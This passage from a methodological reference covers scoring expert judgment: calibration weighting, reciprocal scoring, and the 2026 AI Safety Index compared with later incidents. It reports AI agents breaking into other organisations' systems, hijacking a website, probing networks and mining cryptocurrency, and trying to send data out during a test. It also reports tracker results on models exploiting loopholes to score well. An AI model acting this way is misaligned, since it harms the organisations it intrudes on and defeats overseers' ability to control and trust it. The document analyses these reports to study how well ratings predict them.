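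The three numbers create four intervals. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. The analyst measures how far the actual shares, s, differ from the expected shares, p, which are 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent:

difference = 2 × number of questions × sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance alone. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes it as a p-value, which scientists use to decide whether to reject a hypothesis. A high score means that chance could easily explain the expert's mistakes.

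An expert could get a high score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also measures informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a narrow part of the plausible range. Suppose the plausible answers run from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 10, 50 and 90 gets an informativeness score of about 0.04, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. Multiplying the two scores gives each expert's weight, as in this invented panel:

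| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Overconfident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | Under 0.1% |

A very overconfident expert gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence, because statistical accuracy can vary by a factor of thousands, while informativeness usually varies much less. Analysts can also set a minimum accuracy and give experts below it no weight.

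Finally, the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the real question. If the three experts put the chance of more than 1,000 civilian deaths next year at 10, 2 and 1 percent, the weighted average is about 8 percent, compared with 4.3 percent under equal weights.

Testing the experts seems worthwhile. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the classical model from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, combinations that weighted experts by performance were more accurate and more informative than those that weighted them equally.

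But a combination has an unfair advantage if the analyst tests it on the same questions used to set the weights. This is a serious concern when the sample is small. If two of the overconfident expert's six answers in the outer intervals had fallen in the middle ones instead, that expert's statistical accuracy would have risen from 0.10 to 0.62, and their share of the weight from 24 to 66 percent, more than the cautious expert's. Equal weights avoid this instability because they don't depend on the calibration questions.

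The fairest test of performance weighting would use the answers to the real questions, but those often arrive decades later or never. Researchers therefore set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* did this for a panel on whether invasive fish would settle in Lake Erie. The performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat worse on new questions than on those used to set the weights, but still better than equally weighted forecasts.

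Researchers have disagreed about how to run such tests and how much of the advantage remains under them. Cooke (2013) notes in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that researchers tried to test the method this way after a database of past studies became public in 2008. Using only a few questions to set the weights makes it hard to tell good experts from bad ones, but using most of them leaves too few to tell whether one combination is better than another.

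Leaving out one question at a time keeps nearly all the questions for setting the weights, but it puts performance weights at a disadvantage. If an expert made a bad mistake on the omitted question, the weights no longer reflect it, so the expert gets extra influence on the very question they got badly wrong. Performance weights could therefore do poorly because of the test's design. They could also do well on a single panel by luck. Cooke co-wrote much of the research supporting the method, so independent tests would be more convincing, especially if they fixed in advance which questions set the weights and which test them.

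Even a clear advantage on calibration questions would not show that the chosen experts are better at predicting catastrophes. The method tests ranges for ordinary quantities, and in a set of 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would on average have only one true answer above their high values. This provides almost no evidence about whether events that an expert calls one-in-a-thousand are that rare. An analyst would need about 1,000 questions to see even one such event on average.

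The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project stayed ahead on new questions in the second year, which is some evidence that skill carries over from one set of questions to another. But those questions were also mostly short-term and about fairly ordinary events, so, like the records of bank examiners and clinicians, they are weak evidence about catastrophes. Calibration questions about proxy events such as smaller massacres would be a closer test, though their answers take longer to collect. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, already call that method "fairly demanding" for the people who run it.

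### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

Some questions will never have a known answer, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented, and others will not have one for decades. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and rewards each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to work hard to find the true answer, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

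Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method with 1,284 people recruited online. They asked participants ten questions about what would happen about four weeks later, on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and share prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win $100 for forecasts close to the real outcome, another for forecasts close to those of 17 superforecasters, and the third through a random draw.

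Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure, which compared people's middle estimates with the outcomes. The median standardised errors, where lower is better, were −0.52 for reciprocal scoring, −0.53 for ordinary scoring and −0.34 for the random draw. On a second measure, which used five points from each person's range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did significantly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) and achieved only about two-thirds of ordinary scoring's improvement over the random draw.

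The second result may be weaker evidence than it seems. Karger and colleagues scored each of the five points by its squared distance from the true value, which penalises people for giving wide ranges even when wide ranges are justified. The reciprocal group might therefore have been less accurate or only less certain. The 17 superforecasters also expected to be scored on real outcomes, so the people predicting their answers had a target tied to the truth. Real uses of the method lack this advantage, because nobody can be scored against the truth on an unanswerable question.

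Karger and colleagues came closer to that situation in a second study, in the summer of 2020. Two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of Covid-19, as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for the effects on deaths in 2020. They expected the largest reduction from combining a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order.

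Some later research supported part of the ranking. The forecasters had expected a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to have little effect, and a study of 114 European regions found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters also ranked the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, though the orders studied were often less strict than the one the forecasters ranked.

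The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000, compared with almost 379,000 reported deaths. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the United States had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters scored in the ordinary way might have made the same mistake, but this method could not penalise it and would have highly rewarded predictions close to a mistaken median.

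Karger and colleagues recognise that people can agree without being accurate. In their example, three people predict deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick internet search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. If everyone knows that at least one person will do the careful work, and believes that careful work leads to the same answer, then all three should do it. The prize then no longer rewards laziness, but careful people can still share a false assumption.

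Reciprocal scoring can also discourage an expert from reporting unusual information. Suppose a specialist puts the risk of a massacre at 6 percent because she read an article in a local language, but expects the other group to say 2 percent. The method rewards her for saying 2 percent. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. But few countries have 50 specialists available. With five people on the other team, the chance is 59 percent, and anyone who did find the article would still have to persuade enough colleagues to move the median. In a survey after the Covid-19 study, seven of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of about 15 percent.

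Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum tries to protect minority views. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 30 percent of a panel says a country is in serious danger, but the panel predicted on average that only 20 percent would. Panelists who answered "danger" score ln(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41, and those who answered "safe" score ln(70 ÷ 80), or about −0.13. Panelists also get points for predicting the shares accurately. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. People who see danger usually expect a larger share of the panel to see it than people who don't, so an honest answer has a good chance of being more common than the group expects.

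Karger and colleagues report that researchers have found the method makes people more honest in online surveys. This helps when raters might change their answers to please an employer or a government, but honest raters can still be wrong. For example, if 90 percent of a panel in 2010 had sincerely called Egypt's government stable, and the panel had predicted that 85 percent would, "stable" would have received a positive score and "unstable" a negative one.

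In his 2011 memo on mass violence, Tetlock suggested asking experts which of their colleagues would overestimate or underestimate a danger, and giving more weight to those who predicted other people's judgements and mistakes well. Identifying a mistake requires an outside standard, such as questions that have since resolved. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using both kinds of evidence for threats to humanity's survival, by supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' judgements. They accept that the gains in knowledge might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

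## Expert ratings of AI developers and the incidents of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a widely reported expert rating in which a panel grades the safety practices of nine AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. It published the Index's fourth edition in July 2026. That summer, some of these companies' models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, so the grades can be roughly compared with events.

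### How the panel grades a company

The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by their position on Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators cover both a company's models, including their results on standard safety tests, and the company itself, including whether employees can safely report a danger. The evidence, collected until 3 June 2026, came from company documents, news reports, outside research and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered.

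Seven reviewers, most of them university professors, then graded the domains closest to their own expertise from A+ to F, using standards meant to be the same for every company. Reviewers had no fixed weights to follow within a domain, so one could give the most weight to outside testing and another to rewards for people who report flaws. The institute converted the grades to points, with 4 for an A, 2 for a C and 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains equally.

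| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
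| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Averaging the domains equally gives some indicators more influence than others. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, has four indicators, while information sharing has ten. If a reviewer gave equal weight to the indicators within each domain, each one on existential safety would count for 4.2 percent of the total and each one on information sharing for 1.7 percent.

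The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the panel's inter-rater reliability. An average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Still, the published averages show some disagreement. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. A D- is worth less than one point and each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so if every reviewer had given Mistral an F in the other five, its overall score would have been at most about 0.17. It scored 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given it a better grade in a domain that it failed on average.

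Disagreement of this kind could easily change the order of companies with similar scores. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by 0.03, which is three times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. Such disagreement is much less likely to change the order of Meta and Z.ai, whose scores differ by 0.44. The institute could let outsiders check reliability by publishing each reviewer's grades without names.

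Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The panel was nearly the same, and 35 of the 37 indicators were unchanged. But one of the two new indicators covers serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI because its Grok model had generated sexualised images of real people, including children. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey. Its lower grade could therefore reflect worse conduct, a new indicator or less information.

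### What the grades measure

The institute presents its grades as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI. Like the Fragile States Index, a grade describes present conditions, in this case a company's practices in early June 2026, as far as outsiders could see them. The institute does not specify a probability, an event or a time window, so no later event could show that Anthropic's 2.66 was too high.

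Some of the indicators could still be leading ones. One is whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misbehaviour by models it uses internally, which ought to affect the chance that a model escapes from a test. Others, such as whether the company endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence or answered the institute's survey, have no obvious connection to an escape. Because reviewers graded whole domains, no company has a separate grade for its internal controls, and nobody can test whether that indicator predicts incidents better than the rest.

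Much of the Index measures disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose their protections. It also warns that safety culture is hard to measure, that standard tests understate real harm, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

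The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. This doesn't prove that answering raised their grades, since a generally open company would probably both answer surveys and publish more about its safety work. The sheet on serious incidents given to reviewers also lists survey answers about emergency procedures under Alibaba, which did not return the survey. The institute's summary credits Z.ai with procedures of this kind, so the answers may be Z.ai's, entered under Alibaba by mistake.

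Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share this concern. As with V-Dem's experts, shared pessimism would change the companies' ranking only if it affected some companies' grades more than others'. That could happen where an indicator grades companies on their leaders' views, such as the one that covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Reviewers found Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies, and a panel that shared Mistral's opinion might have graded it less harshly.

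Mistral had a different objection, telling Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so customers can run the models themselves and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

The objection has some merit, since a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall every copy or stop users from removing its safeguards, and one of the indicators concerns protection against such removal. But openness alone does not explain Mistral's last place, because Alibaba also publishes weights for models in its Qwen family and scored 0.87. Mistral could keep its models open and still publish the safety framework it promised at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

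### SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and shared evidence

SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks, the documents explaining how they will handle catastrophic risks. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process, with equal weight for each of these four areas. A framework gets 0 percent for a practice it does not mention, 25 percent for sparse details and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. A statement that the company "may consider" a step scores lower than a firm commitment to take it.

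Anthropic scored 34 percent overall, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median for all twelve companies was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so even the leaders omitted commitments that competitors had already made.

SaferAI's scores are easier to dispute than the Index's because Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 of them. But the scores do not show how closely independent raters would agree. One researcher did the initial scoring in three areas and another did it in the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, and the team kept reviewing them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent.

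A high score shows that a company has made a commitment, but not that the commitment is good or that the company will keep it. A company could earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. Stelling and colleagues think that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but they do not test this assumption.

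The scores also become outdated when companies rewrite their policies. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Reviewers for the Index criticised the newer version for weakening the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards proved inadequate.

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates developers on a wider range of measures against catastrophic risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, it gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. They attribute the difference to SaferAI's narrow focus on written commitments. Meta's framework sets out specific threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording that leaves decisions open. AI Lab Watch also covers areas such as published safety research.

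Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the Index, and the two sources agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs, all except Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would give, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for the Index's domain on safety frameworks and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a commitment, the company could lose credit in both ratings. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for the Index's domain on existential safety.

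The overlap is limited, because the institute's reviewers set their own grades and the safety frameworks domain makes up only a sixth of the overall score. But all three ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so they could all overrate a company that writes well about safety. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of these ratings with later events.

### A simple test against the incidents

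The following test, devised for this reference, uses the Index's overall scores. A company counts as having an incident if it disclosed or confirmed, after 3 June 2026, that its models had entered another organisation's systems without authorisation. Attacks that people carried out with a model's help don't count, so the test excludes a 2025 case in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool for espionage.

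By October, four companies met the definition. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had probably attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reports up to October said that Meta and Google had also confirmed unauthorised entry by their own models.

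The other five companies did not meet the definition by October, though there were some borderline cases, the closest involving Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports a claim by Cohere, a Canadian competitor, that a Qwen model tried to send data to an Alibaba Cloud server during a security test. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* adds that the attempt failed because the test system had no internet connection. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and critics questioned its testing method. The model did not enter an outside system, and the accusation came from a rival rather than from Alibaba.

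The Index also includes an earlier case at Alibaba. During training, an experimental agent probed internal networks and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Alibaba's researchers described this in a paper well before the cut-off date, and the Index's reviewers credited the company with handling it properly.

xAI had a different kind of security failure. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* describes how outside researchers found that a flaw had exposed private material through apps people had built with xAI's programming agent. The agent had not broken into anyone's system.

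The four companies with disclosed incidents were the four with the best grades. In all 20 possible pairs of a company with an incident and one of the five without, the company with the incident had the better grade. Using low grades to predict incidents would therefore have given an AUC of zero, the worst possible result. If the four companies had been picked at random from the nine, the chance of picking exactly the top four would have been 1 in 126. That figure overstates the evidence, because the outcome was chosen after the incidents were known and the incidents may not be independent.

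The result hardly depends on how Meta and Google are classified. If only OpenAI and Anthropic are counted as having had an incident, the company with the incident has the better grade in all 14 pairs. The result is also similar for each of the six domains. In four, every company with an incident has a better grade than every company without one. In the other two, current harms and existential safety, the company with the incident has the better grade in 17.5 of 20 pairs, counting ties as half.

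Later disclosures could have a larger effect. The count for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral runs only to October, so the split may not have held until the end of the year. A disclosure by Z.ai would leave the result at 20 of 20 pairs, because Z.ai is next in the ranking, while one by Mistral would reduce it to 16 of 20. In either case, low grades would still have failed to identify the companies that disclosed incidents.

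### Why better grades might go with more disclosed incidents

The grade and the outcome both partly measure a company's openness. The test counts disclosures, and companies get credit on the Index for disclosing things, since its indicators include their commitments to report serious incidents and their record of doing so. The result therefore does not show that safety work causes break-ins or that the grades should be reversed.

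This is detection bias, which arises when events are more likely to be found or disclosed in some cases than in others. To disclose a break-in, a company must monitor its agents, recognise what they have done and decide to tell the public. A company that does none of this will disclose no break-ins, whatever its models do. Detection is harder still for developers that publish their models' weights, because they usually can't see what happens on a customer's computers.

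Much about an incident can remain unknown. The Russian business publication Инк reports that an international group of researchers observed more than a dozen agents on the cloud service of the Chinese company Tencent. Between 28 September and 8 October, the agents made about 2,800 attempts to get into Amap, a mapping service owned by Alibaba. The researchers found no sign that the agents had reached any closed systems, and could not establish which model the agents were using or developing. Neither Tencent nor Alibaba commented. Even if the attempts had succeeded, the test would not have assigned an incident to any of the nine companies.

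In an older case, from January 2025, outside researchers found that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to anyone on the internet and exposed more than a million records, including users' conversations with its chatbot. The company secured the database within about half an hour of the researchers' warning but never replied to them, and the public knows about the leak only because these outsiders happened to look.

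The number of tasks a developer runs also affects whether it counts as having an incident. Suppose a careful developer runs ten million agent tasks a year and one in a million ends in a break-in, while a careless developer runs 200,000 tasks and five in a million do. The careful developer can expect about ten break-ins and the careless one about one. If the careful developer discloses 80 percent of its break-ins and the careless one 20 percent, they can expect eight disclosures and 0.2. The careful developer is then almost certain to count as having an incident, while the careless one has about an 18 percent chance, even though each of its tasks is five times as likely to end in a break-in. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affected the early tests of political ratings that counted investors' losses without counting their investments.

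More capable models can also do more damage. A model too weak to break into a protected system will never do so, even if its developer's safeguards are poor. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A company with such a model has reason to invest more in safety, which may improve its grade, but it also has more dangerous capabilities to contain. Companies with higher grades could therefore have more incidents even if every safety measure reduced the risk. A fairer comparison would use companies with equally capable models and similar amounts of testing, but nine companies are too few for that.

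The four companies may also provide fewer than four independent cases. Developers sometimes use the same outside contractor to run tests, and a single mistake in the contractor's set-up can cause incidents at several of them. Counting those incidents separately would treat one fault as repeated evidence about the grades. The Arab uprisings posed the same problem for political ratings because they were connected.

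Some incidents also happened before the cutoff for evidence used in the grades. Anthropic's disclosure in July concerned tests that went back to April. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that reportedly turned a German programmers' website into a message board for themselves in May and June. Reviewers could not consider such events if nobody had made them public, and a grade from June cannot forecast something that happened in April. A strict test of prediction would include only incidents that began after 3 June.

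The institute never claimed to predict which company's models would break into other systems. Its grades also cover privacy, whistleblowing, lobbying and military work, and a company could deserve a better grade for all of these while being more likely to have this kind of incident. The test's outcome measure is also crude, because it does not distinguish one minor intrusion from several serious ones and leaves out other harms, such as the sexualised images for which reviewers criticised xAI.

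The reviewers' written comments matched what happened more closely than their ranking of the companies did. The panel gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety and complained that companies did not examine the risks of internal model use closely enough. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The comments concerned the stage at which the Hugging Face attack took place, when a model was still being tested. But the panel criticised nearly every company in this domain, so it would have seemed right whichever company had the incident.

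A regulator that inspected the five worst-graded companies first, expecting to find the next break-in there, would have missed all four companies with disclosed incidents. An insurer that gave discounts for good grades might have lost money on claims for such incidents. Neither could safely treat disclosure as a sign of danger instead, because that would punish companies for reporting, unless the law required all of them to report.

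Outside tests of models avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker, based on 17 sets of tests, that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One set measures how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of cases, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Z.ai's open-weight model was among the worst. These results match the Index's ranking fairly well.

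Google's results match the grades less closely. Google DeepMind's grade was far better than xAI's, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of cases, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. On another set of tests, which used hidden instructions to manipulate the models, two other Google models did best. A company's result can therefore depend on which model and which behaviour the tester chooses.

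The tracker is also a poor substitute for a record of incidents. Gray Swan tested models that were available in December, and OpenAI may have changed its training after the summer's events. A low rate of cheating in 25 test scenarios is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Cohere estimated that the Qwen model attempted its unwanted connection in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. On a service handling ten million actions a week, that could still mean up to 100 attempts. Whether a model breaks into an outside system also depends on the developer's safeguards, because even a model that often misbehaves cannot reach one from a properly closed test environment.

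## What a scored record for AI developers would require

To score ratings of AI developers, an evaluator must compare the ratings with events, and catastrophes are too rare to provide enough of them. The following calculations, made for this reference, show how long it could take to observe enough events. They cover the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. A company-year is one company observed for one year.

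Suppose that none of the nine causes a catastrophe in a given year. If all of them carry the same yearly risk p, independently of each other, the highest risk consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence comes from the equation used earlier for records without events:

(1 − p)⁹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.28

One quiet year can't rule out a yearly risk as high as 28 percent for each company. Ruling out a risk above 2 percent would take 149 quiet company-years, or almost 17 years for the same companies.

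The evaluator also needs some events to find out whether ratings separate riskier companies from safer ones. The table assumes that each company can have at most one event a year.

| Yearly risk per company | Years until ten events | Years until 55 events |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56 | 306 |
| 10% | 11 | 61 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 20 |

By the earlier estimate, detecting a difference of 0.10 in AUC between two methods requires 55 events. Ten events would allow only a crude check, and at an annual risk of 30 percent per company, they would take about 33 company-years to accumulate. A rating with an AUC of 0.75 would then have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.95, so the evaluator could tell that the rating was better than guessing, but not whether it was mediocre or excellent.

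Even this is optimistic, because companies may use the same contractors, software and training methods. In the extreme case, one shared fault would affect all nine companies or none, so a quiet year would count as a single trial and the upper bound would be 95 percent instead of 28. For intermediate cases, statisticians use this approximation:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.3, nine companies provide about as much information on the average risk as 2.6 independent ones.

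A shared fault does less harm to a ranking, since it raises every company's risk. A bigger problem for rankings is that companies tend to change little from one year to the next. Four years of data make 36 company-years but still cover only nine companies. If one careless company had an incident every year, a panel that had recognised its carelessness once would get credit four times. An evaluator can limit both problems by grouping incidents with a common cause and by checking whether the result holds when each company is left out in turn.

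### Choosing a proxy event

The table suggests scoring a proxy event that happens to a company roughly every three years, but even a threshold that sounds modest can make an event far too rare for that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey by its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. If such an event happened at all, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031.

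Multiplying the two medians gives about 16 percent by 2031, or roughly 3 percent a year for the whole world. At that rate, ten such events would take more than 300 years. This method is rough, and the rate could rise, but events this large are too rare for an evaluator to build a record on.

Smaller candidates include a model's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems and the theft of a model's weights. As with near misses in politics, small incidents may have different causes from catastrophes. A simple formula shows what a proxy leaves out:

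risk of catastrophe = (risk of proxy × chance that it becomes a catastrophe) + risk by other routes

Suppose company A has a 40 percent yearly chance of a break-in, and one break-in in 1,000 would become a catastrophe. Company B has a 10 percent chance, but its models are more capable, so one break-in in 100 would become a catastrophe. B's yearly risk of a catastrophe from a break-in is 0.1 percent, and A's is 0.04 percent. A panel that rated A as more dangerous would score well if break-ins were used as the proxy, even though B has the higher risk of catastrophe by this route.

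Whoever judges the outcomes could record whether the model in each incident only left its test environment, or went on to reach an outside system, do damage there and continue after people tried to stop it. If ratings also predicted which incidents went further, there would be more reason to trust the proxy. However, a company with no break-ins could still release a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. Each route to catastrophe needs its own proxy and score, because a panel might understand one route and not another.

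Experts can also link a measurable capability to a catastrophe. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* summarises a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Anyone can check whether a model has passed the test, but the fivefold increase in risk is much harder to check, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent at the lower yearly risk and still 86 percent at the higher one.

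### A design that can be scored

A scoreable design starts with an event defined precisely enough that people with opposite views would agree on whether it happened. A question in the LEAP survey shows how much the wording matters. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a "yes" because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had foreseen the government stepping in would get no credit for it.

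Raters should give a probability for each company over a fixed window, and submit it privately before they see anyone else's. Privacy prevents copying, protects raters from pressure by companies, and stops the forecasts from changing the outcomes. But if a panel put a company's risk at 60 percent, keeping this secret for a year would be hard to defend. The organiser could tell the company and its regulator, and log how they responded. The evaluator would then face the difficulties with prevented events described earlier, but would know which forecasts they affected.

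The judge should be independent of both the raters and the companies, which has not always been the case at LEAP. In a survey in April and May 2026, LEAP asked whether more than half of its own panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for a reasonable price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 80 percent. A vote can settle whether a vague concept applies, but it lets panelists judge their own forecasts.

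A predicted share of votes is also easy to confuse with a probability. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert's answer was 23 percent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after criticism. An expert who was sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" might think rapid progress had almost no chance of happening.

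Two questions written for this reference show how the design could work for each company:

1. Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an AI agent run by the company or its contractors enter another organisation's computer system without permission, when no person told it to? Several entries count as one "yes". The judge decides by 30 June 2028 and may use evidence from any source.
2. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will one of the company's models cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage? "Cause" means that the event would probably not have happened without the model.

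Suppose the answer to the first question turns out to be "yes" for three of the nine companies. The table shows scores for two invented forecasters and for a benchmark that gives every company a base rate of 30 percent.

| Forecast | Four companies, three with the event | Other five companies, none with the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 0.223 | 0.639 |
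| Forecaster A | 60% | 10% | 0.099 | 0.331 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 50% | 0.410 | 1.164 |

A looks far better than B, but a single year proves little. Someone who picked four of the nine companies at random would include all three that had the event about 5 percent of the time. If 20 people all guessed this way, the chance that at least one would do as well as A is 62 percent. The organiser should therefore publish every rater's scores over several years, not only those of the year's winner.

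The second question is less useful for comparing forecasters. Suppose that A gives each company a 5 percent chance and B gives each 0.1 percent. If nothing happens by the end of 2031, B gets the better score, even if A's estimate was closer to the true risk. If 5 percent were correct for each company and the risks were independent, there would still be a 63 percent chance of no event. If one company caused such an event, A would score better, with 0.103 against B's 0.111 on the Brier score and 0.38 against 0.77 on the logarithmic score (lower is better on both). An organiser could reasonably collect answers to the second question now but wait before using them to rank forecasters.

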